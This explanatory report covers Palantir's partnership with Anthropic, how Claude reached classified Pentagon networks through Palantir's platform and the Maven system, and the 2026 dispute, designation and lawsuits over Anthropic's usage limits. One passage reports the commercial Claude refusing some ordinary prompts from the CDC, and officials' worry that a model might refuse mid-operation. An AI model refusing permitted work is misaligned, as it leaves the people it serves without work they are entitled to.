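# Palantir's work with Anthropic and its technology chief's statement that he does not regret it

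## The two companies and how Claude reached the Pentagon through Palantir, to the end of 2025

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the US software company Palantir, told an interviewer in October 2026 that Palantir had been "stuck in the middle" of a clash between the AI developer Anthropic and the Pentagon. He said that he did not regret working with Anthropic and that Palantir was still working with the company (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*).

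The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War. Early in 2026 it came into dispute with Anthropic, which would not permit the use of its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later replaced Claude in the Palantir-built system that US forces use to gather intelligence and plan operations. Palantir was involved in the dispute because it had brought Claude onto classified networks, which are closed government computer networks for secret information that run only approved software.

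### What the two companies sell

Palantir sells software that combines an organisation's scattered records so that its staff can work on them in one place. The company was founded in 2003. Its first programs helped US intelligence agencies with counterterrorism investigations, and it later began selling to commercial firms. By the end of 2025 it had 954 customers and annual revenue of $4.5 billion, according to its *Form 10-K*, the yearly report to the US securities regulator. Government customers supplied 54% of that revenue, or roughly $2.4 billion, and 74% of the total came from the United States. A dispute with the US government would therefore affect Palantir's largest line of business.

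Palantir's early history explains why it came to sell infrastructure for other firms' AI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar*, which predates the October 2026 remark in the same newsletter, Sankar recalled that Palantir had built its first analysis tool on the assumption that customers had already integrated their data. They all claimed they had, but the data was "a complete mess". The tools Palantir then wrote to integrate it turned out to be worth more than the analysis it had set out to sell.

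Sankar described the products to Stratechery as layers. Apollo, at the bottom, installs and updates the software wherever the customer's machines are. Foundry sits above it and integrates the data. Gotham, on top, is the version for defence and intelligence. It combines satellite images, video, written reports and sensor readings into one picture of what is happening that officers can use to plan. In 2023 Palantir added a fourth product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). It connects a customer's data to large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and write. The models come from outside Palantir. Some are commercial products, and others are open-source models that the customer can host.

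Anthropic, which makes models of that kind, is a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Its model family is called Claude, and it earns money from Claude through subscriptions and metered use. According to *Claude for government*, an Anthropic product page from autumn 2026, a business pays $20 a month per user plus a charge for usage, while a US government agency buys a block of prepaid usage with a hard cap and no charge per user. Organisations can also get Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, where they usually pay by the token, which is a word or part of one.

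Sankar was Palantir's thirteenth employee. He joined in 2006 and is also an executive vice president, with degrees in engineering from Cornell and in management science from Stanford, according to Palantir's *Executive Management* page. The Hudson Institute, a think tank where he used to be a trustee, credits him in its biography *Shyam Sankar* with devising the "forward deployed engineer", a role that Palantir's way of working depends on.

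When Sankar talks about the Pentagon and its suppliers, he does so as both a supplier's executive and an Army officer. On 13 June 2025 he became a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve, in a new unit for technology executives who advise senior officers part-time and keep their civilian jobs, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, joined with him. Meta and OpenAI both compete with Anthropic. In the unit's first year, its advice influenced work on munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own factories, and strategy for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). The Army does not list the choice of AI models among these subjects.

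### From an analyst's question to an answer

The division of labour between the two companies is easiest to see in a hypothetical query, such as an intelligence analyst asking which fuel depots near a certain port have received deliveries this week.

1. Before she asks anything, Palantir's software has already connected to the source records, which might be satellite images, port logs, sensor readings and written reports. A layer called the Ontology maps those records to things that an analyst would recognise. A row in a shipping table and a shape in a photograph can then both belong to the same depot.
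2. The analyst types her question into an application. The software checks what she may see, which can depend on her role, on the purpose of her task and on how long she has been granted access. Records outside those limits drop out at this point.
3. AIP puts together a text for the model. It contains the question, the permitted records that bear on it, and a list of tools, such as a search of deliveries by date, that the model may call on.
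4. AIP sends this text to Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud inside an environment that Palantir operates. Claude returns either an answer or a request to use one of the tools. If it is a request, AIP runs the tool under the same access rules and sends the result back for another round.
5. The answer appears on the analyst's screen, and the software can keep a log of the exchange. Where the answer would set something in motion (a second satellite pass over the depot, say), the customer can require a person to approve it first.

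The descriptions of the access rules, tools, logs and human review points come from Palantir's account of its own products, so they cover what the software can do, not how any particular military unit has set it up. The back-and-forth in the fourth step is how language models with tools generally work.

None of the five steps needs anyone at Anthropic. The model receives whatever Palantir's software passes to it, and the analyst may see no sign of Anthropic except in the quality of the answers. Palantir holds the connection to the data and to the user, Amazon supplies the machines, and Anthropic supplies the model. The model is important, because without a capable one the system would only be a very good way to store and search files. But it is a component of another company's product, which matters for who gets to set the rules for its use.

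### Why Anthropic needed a host

A lab's model needs security approval before a US agency can use it. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, sets security standards for cloud services across the federal government so that each agency does not have to repeat the same review. The Pentagon also has its own scale of Impact Levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6, or IL6, covers classified information up to "secret", one step below top secret, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a news report from November 2024.

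Anthropic explains that FedRAMP and the Impact Levels certify cloud services, whereas an AI model is software that has to run inside a service with the right certificate. A lab can therefore build its own environment and take it through the review, or put its model into an environment that someone else has already taken through. FedScoop's *Palantir, Anthropic, Google deepen ties on government AI use with Claude partnership* described the same choice in April 2025 and noted that Anthropic had shown interest in getting its own authorisation but was using other companies' for the time being. A software trade group's representative told FedScoop that a FedRAMP approval "really becomes a license to participate".

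The choice was narrower for secret information, because few companies held IL6 accreditation. Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, were among them.

Amazon also had the accreditation and AWS could have hosted Claude alone, so the accreditation does not explain why Anthropic needed Palantir. A more plausible explanation is that Palantir also had the customers, the contracts and the data connections. A model on a secret server is of limited use to an agency if it has no link to the agency's records. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) observed that companies that had already mastered the government's complicated purchasing rules had an advantage as Washington rushed to adopt AI.

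Like Anthropic, Meta went through contractors. In the same period it opened its Llama models to US defence and intelligence work through fourteen partners, including Palantir, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. So Palantir was already dealing with more than one lab in 2024, and Claude was one of several models it could offer.

### The Maven Smart System

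The Palantir product at the centre of the later dispute is the Maven Smart System, usually called Maven. It is named after Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to use software to identify objects in drone footage. In October 2022, as the Pentagon was dividing the project among different offices, an official complained that Congress was holding up the transfer (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

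By 2024 Palantir had a working prototype with a limited number of users. The Army awarded it a five-year, $480 million contract, announced on 29 May that year, to extend the system to thousands of people on the Joint Staff and in five combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in a region or of a certain kind). The five were Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation Command, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024).

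Maven does something close to the first steps of the analyst's query above. It takes in satellite imagery, location data and other feeds, and can flag possible targets automatically. Palantir's Andrew Locke told Albon that the US military has at times struggled to see where its own formations are because the position data comes from many separate sources, and that Maven puts them all on one map. Palantir's staff also mentioned logistics and coordinating fire between services.

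The 2024 contract required Palantir to integrate AI from other companies into Maven. Shannon Clark, Palantir's head of defence growth, told reporters that the company meant to bring in any new data system or AI tool that the government bought and wanted in Maven. From the start of the production contract, then, Maven was meant to include outside models, and the government had a large say in which ones.

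Maven has grown a great deal since:

- In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling, the most it may spend, to more than $1 billion.
- In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of the fiscal year. Such a programme has its own settled place in the defence budget.
- The number of users went from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by 22 September, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference. He connected the jump with Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran.

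Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported all three. At the same conference Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Both men were there to promote the system, and neither said how much of this work any language model had done. But the military's use of Maven is clearly growing. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. It also supports budgeting, logistics and checks on forces' readiness, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that the Marine Corps widened its own licence from 1 October 2026.

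When the Pentagon decided in 2026 to remove Claude, a growing share of the military depended on a system that used it, and Palantir had to keep that system running.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2025

On 7 November 2024, Palantir and Anthropic announced a partnership with AWS to give US intelligence and defence agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models on classified networks. Claude had become available in AIP on AWS earlier that month. Claude ran through Amazon SageMaker, a service for hosting models, inside Palantir's IL6 environment. The companies expected agencies to use it to process large amounts of data quickly, find patterns, review and draft documents, and help officials make decisions in urgent situations "while preserving their decision-making authorities".

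Sankar said in that announcement that Palantir was proud to be "the first industry partner to bring Claude models to classified environments". He also described an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents, built with AIP and Claude, to cut part of its underwriting from two weeks to three hours. The figures deserve some caution because they come from a vendor describing an unnamed client, but the example shows that the two companies were already working together for commercial customers before the government deal. That commercial work is relevant to the claim that Palantir "still" works with Anthropic.

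The word "first" applies only to classified work. Anthropic had put some Claude models on GovCloud, Amazon's service for government computing, in the summer of 2024, and it says its earliest federal deployments came before the Palantir deal.

In April 2025 the two companies made a second arrangement. Anthropic had supplied part of Palantir's product in the AIP deal, but now it would offer its own Claude application to federal workers through FedStart, a Palantir service that lets other software companies run their products inside Palantir's approved environment. Palantir said that the application would meet the FedRAMP High standard and IL5, that Google's cloud would host it, and that it could reach millions of government employees in the coming months. On 23 April Google described its side of the deal in *Google Public Sector and Palantir collaborate to bring Google Cloud to FedStart* (Palmer,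 2025), which named Anthropic as its example of a company that would benefit.

The current product differs from part of this plan. Anthropic's current page lists Claude for Government, the application that runs on FedStart, as approved at FedRAMP High but not at IL5, with a classified version in pilot. Claude for Government still runs inside Palantir's environment and appears under Palantir's name in the government's public register of approved services. This is probably the most concrete evidence that the companies' relationship continued after the clash with the Pentagon, and it does not depend on what anyone recalled in an interview.

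Anthropic was meanwhile opening other routes. On 2 April 2025 it announced approval for Claude on Google's cloud in *Claude on Google Cloud’s Vertex AI* (2025). Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock FedRAMP High* covers a further approval, on Amazon's Bedrock service.

| Route to Claude | Cloud | Security level announced | Inside Palantir's environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir's AIP, November 2024 | Amazon | IL6 (secret) | Yes |
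| Google's Vertex AI, April 2025 | Google | FedRAMP High, IL2 | No |
| Claude application through FedStart, April 2025 | Google | FedRAMP High, IL5 | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud, later in 2025 | Amazon | FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 | No |

Agencies could soon get Claude for unclassified work without Palantir. For classified work, Anthropic also built separate models for national security customers, called Claude Gov, which ran on Amazon's infrastructure. According to Anthropic, agencies across the national security community were using them by July 2025.

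That month Anthropic also got its own contract with the Pentagon. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the department's central AI office, gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received awards with the same ceiling. Because the $200 million was a maximum, it gives little indication of what Anthropic earned. The contract was an "other transaction agreement", which the Pentagon uses for prototypes because it is exempt from most of the ordinary purchasing rules. Under the agreement Anthropic would identify where its models could help most, build prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on the Pentagon's data, and advise on how adversaries might misuse AI.

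From then on Anthropic supplied the Pentagon both directly, under its own agreement with the Pentagon's AI office, and through Palantir, which had far larger contracts with the military. When it announced the award, Anthropic named Palantir as the partner through which Claude was part of "mission workflows on classified networks". The companies' announcements of the AIP deal, the FedStart deal and the July award do not mention Maven by name, so they do not establish when Claude first ran there. However, the 2024 Maven contract provided for outside AI, and from November of that year AIP had a version of Claude cleared for secret data.

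Both companies benefited. Anthropic reached classified users eight months before its own Pentagon award, without first having to build an IL6 environment, and could cite that work when the award came. Palantir got a leading model for its AI platform while it was trying to sell that platform to agencies, and a prominent tenant for FedStart. The announcements don't include prices for either deal, so it is unclear which company gained more financially.

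The announcements also give little detail about the conditions that Anthropic attached. When it announced the July award, Anthropic presented its "strict usage policies" as a selling point, naming them alongside safety testing and work on governance as reasons why Claude was suited to sensitive national security work. The announcement gives no sign that the Pentagon objected to the restrictions at the time. But it does not list the uses that the policies ruled out, and the announcements with Palantir do not mention usage policies. In those, neither company explained how Anthropic's rules would bind an agency that used Claude through Palantir's software, under a contract with Palantir.

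## The dispute over military uses of Claude, January to March 2026

The Pentagon began to object to Anthropic's rules in autumn 2025, while the two were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that gives staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to remove all its restrictions on use, so that the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors could use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Neither side disputes this account, which comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought over what followed.

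Officials and reporters have worded the Pentagon's demand in several ways, including "any lawful use" and "all lawful purposes", but each version means that a supplier may not rule out any lawful use of its model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract wording from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. They were already arguing about the terms when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January. The raid drew Palantir into the dispute and seems to have made it much worse.

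### The case for "all lawful purposes"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January. In an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wrote that the Pentagon must have models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he ranked "the risks of imperfect alignment" (a model not doing quite what people want) below the risks of moving too slowly. Three days later he told an audience at SpaceX, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars," according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Since the contract language was to apply to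 every AI supplier, Anthropic would have faced it even without Venezuela.

The Pentagon's argument is mainly about who should decide how the military uses Claude. Congress and the courts limit what the military may do, and elected officials answer to voters for what it does within those limits. If a supplier adds its own limits, a private company that voters cannot remove gets a say in military operations. Hegseth later accused Anthropic of wanting to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

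There was also a practical argument. A senior administration official told the news site Axios that there was a lot of grey area around what the two exceptions covered, and that the Pentagon could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual cases or if Claude might unexpectedly block something (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). This seems like a real problem. If an operator launches a drone towards an area and the drone then chooses which vehicle there to hit, it is not obvious whether that weapon is "fully autonomous", and an officer planning the mission would need to know beforehand.

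Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. A commander in the middle of an attack can't reasonably wait for a supplier to answer the phone. However, the District Court understood Michael to be describing an offer to relax the usage policy in particular cases. It found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict the military's chain of decisions beyond that policy.

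### The case for the two exceptions

On 26 February, Amodei (2026) gave a different kind of reason for each exception in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

Amodei argued that the law does not adequately limit surveillance. The US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of any person's life, automatically and for the whole population. Lawmakers did not have that capability in mind when they wrote the rules. An agency might buy location data for every phone in a city and have Claude work out who attends which political meetings. If that is legal, the "all lawful purposes" term would permit it, but Anthropic's exception would forbid it. Amodei did not object to lawful foreign intelligence work.

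Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought current AI models were not reliable enough to run them and proper safeguards did not yet exist. He called partially autonomous weapons vital, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. The exception for fully autonomous weapons could therefore lapse as the technology improved, whereas the one for surveillance would last at least until the law changed.

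Amodei added that neither use had ever been in Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon and that, to his knowledge, the exceptions had not delayed the military's adoption of Claude. He also accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and promised to help with the handover if it did.

The technology journalist Reed Albergotti objected to this reasoning in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (2026). The maker of a fighter jet may warn the military that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force, he wrote, but it doesn't ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. By that analogy, Anthropic could have stated the limits of its product and left the decision to the customer. The argument works fairly well against the exception for weapons, although a jet pushed past its limits mostly endangers its own pilot, while an unreliable targeting system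 endangers other people. It doesn't address the exception for surveillance, where the worry is that Claude would do the job well.

The Pentagon said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions, Fortune (2026) reported on 27 February. If so, the exceptions would have restricted it little in practice, though by the same reasoning Anthropic would have lost little by dropping them. In one email, Michael asked the company to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use. The two sides could not agree on who would interpret the limits. Anthropic's spokesperson told Fortune that the Pentagon's last draft came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Neither side published the draft at the time, so it is hard to judge how close they came to agreement.

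### The raid in Venezuela and the question to Palantir

On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the US military had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir in the operation to capture Maduro. Reuters repeated the claim but could not immediately verify it (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026).

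Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the active operation as well as in preparing for it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Axios could not confirm what Claude had done and did not yet know whether Palantir's software was involved. Two days later, it reported that the software had been involved. Anthropic would not say whether anyone had used Claude in the raid, only that any use had to comply with its policies (Christou, *US Military Used Anthropic’s AI Model Claude in Venezuela Raid, Report Says*, 2026).

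Albergotti, who gave the most specific account, wrote that Claude reached the screens of officials monitoring the raid through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, but that it "played no meaningful role" in the capture. After speaking to people at Palantir, he reported that such models usually make up 10% to 20% of a custom application, often to make it easier to use. That is a rough figure for Palantir's work in general, and Palantir has an interest in claiming credit for its own part. Claude was probably running in Palantir's software during the raid, but nobody has shown publicly that it affected the outcome.

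What Anthropic and Palantir staff said to each other afterwards is disputed, and it mattered more to the quarrel than anything Claude did.

- **Government officials, unnamed.** On 13 February a senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid. On 15 February a senior official added that an Anthropic executive had put the question to a Palantir executive "in such a way to imply that they might disapprove", given that people had been shot.
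- **A senior Pentagon official, speaking to Albergotti.** The exchange took place during a regular check-in between the two companies. The Palantir executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved, was alarmed that it might resist the use of Claude in a military operation, and reported the conversation to the Pentagon.
- **The Wall Street Journal's sources.** An Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart how the military had used Claude, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. This version is the mildest, since a supplier might ask such a question out of ordinary curiosity about its product.
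- **Anthropic.** The company called the account given to Albergotti "false". It said that it had not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with any industry partner, including Palantir, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

Michael told the story under his own name on the *All-In* podcast in early March. He recalled that when he heard about the question, he wondered "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such operation. Fortune (2026) reported that he took the matter to Hegseth and that it was "a whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, who saw how much they depended on one supplier.

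These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Anthropic's denial does not rule out routine technical conversations, which one would expect at a regular check-in, so someone at Anthropic may well have asked about the raid. The evidence that the question expressed disapproval is much weaker. It is one Palantir executive's impression, made public by government officials who were by then in a dispute with Anthropic. The court record does not settle whether the question expressed disapproval. Michael's declaration refers to an unnamed Anthropic executive and an unnamed software vendor, and the District Court noted that nothing in the record showed whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, about morality or law, or about something else. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that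 the company had no objection to it.

Only Palantir could say what its executive heard and passed on, but the reports by Axios and Albergotti in those weeks contain no on-the-record statement from the company. If the Pentagon official's account is right, Palantir played an active part in the quarrel, because its executive's report made a conversation between two suppliers a matter for the Defense Secretary. Several people briefed on the matter told Albergotti that the exchange led to the rupture. That was probably an exaggeration, since the argument over terms was older, but it suggests how seriously the Pentagon took the report.

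### What each of the three could see, permit or stop

According to the court record, Anthropic's rules bound the Pentagon through a usage policy agreed to by the companies that supply it with Claude, including Palantir. By January 2026 this policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

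| | See | Permit | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not the Pentagon's prompts | Sets the usage policy its partners accept | Cannot alter or shut down a deployed model; can decline to supply new ones |
| Palantir | Its software assembles the prompts and can log them; whether its staff may read them on classified networks is not public | Only what Anthropic's policy allows it to pass on | Could probably disconnect Claude from its software, at the price of disrupting its customer's work |
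| The Pentagon | Its own use | Directs operations, and tests and approves each model before use | Can stop using Claude at any time |

The entries for Palantir are based partly on the company's descriptions of its products and partly on inference, because no public document describes what Palantir can do in a classified system.

The table suggests that Michael's fear was mostly misplaced. Once Claude is on a classified system, Anthropic cannot reach it, and the model does not change by itself. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk from updated models.

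Part of the fear was reasonable, though. Anthropic trains its models to behave in certain ways, and a model can decline a request without anyone at the company being involved. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. The military had versions built for national security work, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each one on realistic prompts before approving it, which made a surprise refusal less likely but couldn't rule one out.

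Palantir could not contractually promise the Pentagon use of Claude for "all lawful purposes", because Anthropic had not given Palantir that right. If the Pentagon had used Claude for something that Anthropic prohibited, Anthropic's complaint would presumably have been against Palantir, which had accepted Anthropic's policy but had not chosen the use. The Pentagon wanted the "all lawful purposes" term to cover contractors and subcontractors, so Palantir couldn't avoid the conflict by acting as an intermediary. Military planners told Albergotti that they worried about relying on a company like Palantir and then learning mid-operation that they could no longer use its product.

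This problem with the arrangement did not depend on Venezuela. In September 2025 Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies, because it would not make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Albergotti reported that Palantir, as a matter of principle, does not try to control how the US government uses its technology. So Palantir was reselling a model whose maker insisted on a kind of control that Palantir rejected for its own products.

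### From the ultimatum to the phase-out

By 17 February, a Pentagon official had told Albergotti that the military was coming to see Anthropic's models as a possible "supply chain risk", and had hinted that it might bar subcontractors such as Palantir from using them. Replacing Claude would not be easy. An official conceded to Axios that the other labs were "just behind" in specialised government applications, and Claude was then the only leading lab's model that Axios could identify on the military's classified systems.

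Hegseth and his deputy met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February, along with Michael and the Pentagon's top lawyer. According to the undisputed account that Anthropic's head of policy gave the court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president compel companies to do work needed for national defence. In his statement two days later, Amodei said that the threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

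In the meeting, Hegseth repeated the claim that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the raid, and Amodei denied it, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

On 26 February Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of hiding behind "effective altruism", a movement that seeks to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and has been prominent in work on AI risk. The same day, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the comments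 from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had yet contacted it directly about the state of the talks.

Hegseth's post placed conflicting demands on Palantir, at least on paper. It prohibited anyone doing business with the US military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Read literally, that covered Palantir's work with Claude for private customers, such as insurers. But the post also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and much of that service ran through Palantir, so the two companies could hardly provide it without dealing with each other.

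Michael set out the Pentagon's whole rationale afterwards, in a four-page memorandum finished on 2 March. Its main complaints were Anthropic's contract terms, the "approval role" that the company had supposedly sought, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memorandum added that during active military operations Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of their technology that was "clearly permitted" under their existing contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor. This appears to be the exchange with Palantir, which had now become part of the formal case against Anthropic. The Pentagon also conceded a point to Anthropic, since by its own account the use had not broken the company's rules.

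Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor, a much narrower exclusion than the one in his post. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that he also notified Congress, and that the government version of Claude had become a favourite with defence staff because it was easy to use. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." This is hard to reconcile with his memorandum of two days earlier, which called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. The federal court in California ruled against the government's actions in August, but in September the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld an exclusion under a different law.

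On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. The order also applied to defence contractors, and officials were to write it into current and future contracts. Palantir therefore had until about 1 September to find another model for the software in which the military used Claude.

In an interview that Fortune (2026) published on 13 March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said there was never a sense that the military would use the AI for domestic surveillance. This supported the Pentagon on one of the two exceptions, although Anthropic's argument had been about what the contract would allow, regardless of any current plan.

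## The supply-chain risk designation: what it forbids Palantir, and the court rulings

Read literally, Hegseth's post of 27 February would have made Palantir choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, but the formal orders of March were narrower. The laws behind them let the Pentagon decide what goes into its own systems, but give it no power over the rest of a contractor's business. So Palantir can lawfully work with Anthropic as long as it keeps Claude out of what it supplies to the Pentagon, although the boundary between that work and the rest of its business isn't entirely clear.

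### The two statutes

The Pentagon sent Anthropic two designation letters, each under a different law, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

The older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, comes from the defence authorisation act for 2011. Congress feared that hostile outsiders could tamper with military computer systems through the global electronics trade, so it let the defence secretary exclude a supplier that posed a "supply chain risk". The law defines this as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, for instance by maliciously adding an unwanted function. National security systems include those used for intelligence, for commanding forces, or as part of a weapon, so Maven almost certainly counts.

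According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the secretary must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would do, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. He can then exclude the supplier from these systems as both a contractor and a subcontractor. Pentagon regulations extend the exclusion to equipment that a contract requires the contractor to use, but not to anything the contractor acquires "incidental to a contract".

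The newer law, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Any federal agency can use it for its own purchases, whereas section 3252 is for the Pentagon. Section 4713 also defines a supply chain risk more broadly, as the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its use. An agency normally has to give the supplier its reasons before using the law.

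Both laws bind the Pentagon's buyers and, through the terms those buyers write into contracts, companies such as Palantir. Neither law forbids a contractor from buying from Anthropic for other purposes, and neither affects a company that sells nothing to the Pentagon.

The choice of law also determined which court would hear the challenge. Cases under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic could bring an ordinary lawsuit in California. On 9 March it sued there and also petitioned the D.C. Circuit.

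### Hegseth's announcement and the formal orders

Hegseth's post made no exception for work unrelated to the military, so a catering company with one contract at an Army base would have had to cancel its Claude subscription. The formal letter of 3 March dealt only with the Pentagon's national security systems.

Anthropic took the narrow view from the start, telling customers in its 27 February statement that a designation could restrict only their use of Claude in Pentagon contract work. The government later took much the same view in the California case, where it conceded that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had no basis in statute. It asked the judge to assume that Hegseth could not have meant the ban, because he had no authority to order it.

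Judge Rita Lin did not accept this. Hegseth had never withdrawn the ban. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer had refused to agree to an order blocking it and said the Pentagon "will take action as needed". Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the ban by quietly giving no more work to companies that ignored it.

Palantir had particular reason to worry about that because it gets more than half of its revenue from government customers, so even a lawful deal with Anthropic could be expensive if it annoyed the Pentagon. According to the District Court, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with doubts about the government's actions, and several law firms suggested that Pentagon contractors reconsider their dealings with it. One partner, which had a multi-million-dollar annual contract with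 Anthropic, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%.

### Four uses of Claude

The table applies the broad and narrow readings to four things that Palantir might do with Claude.

| Palantir's use of Claude | Hegseth's February post | Section 3252 designation and Pentagon removal order, with the government's explanations in court | Early December 2026 |
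|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Inside Maven | No, after the phase-out | No, after the phase-out | No |
| (b) Helping its own engineers write code for a Pentagon contract | No | Yes, unless the Pentagon separately forbids it | Unclear |
| (c) For a civilian agency | No | Yes | Yes, if the agency wants it |
| (d) For a private manufacturer | No | Yes | Yes |

The third column relies on *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a bulletin from the law firm Wiley that lists what Justice Department lawyers told the California court.

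Both readings rule out Claude in Maven once the phase-out ends. The lawyers said, however, that the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on the project. It is hard to say whether Anthropic was one, because the companies have not published the terms on which Palantir obtained Claude for classified work. Either way, the Pentagon's removal order of 5 March applied to Maven.

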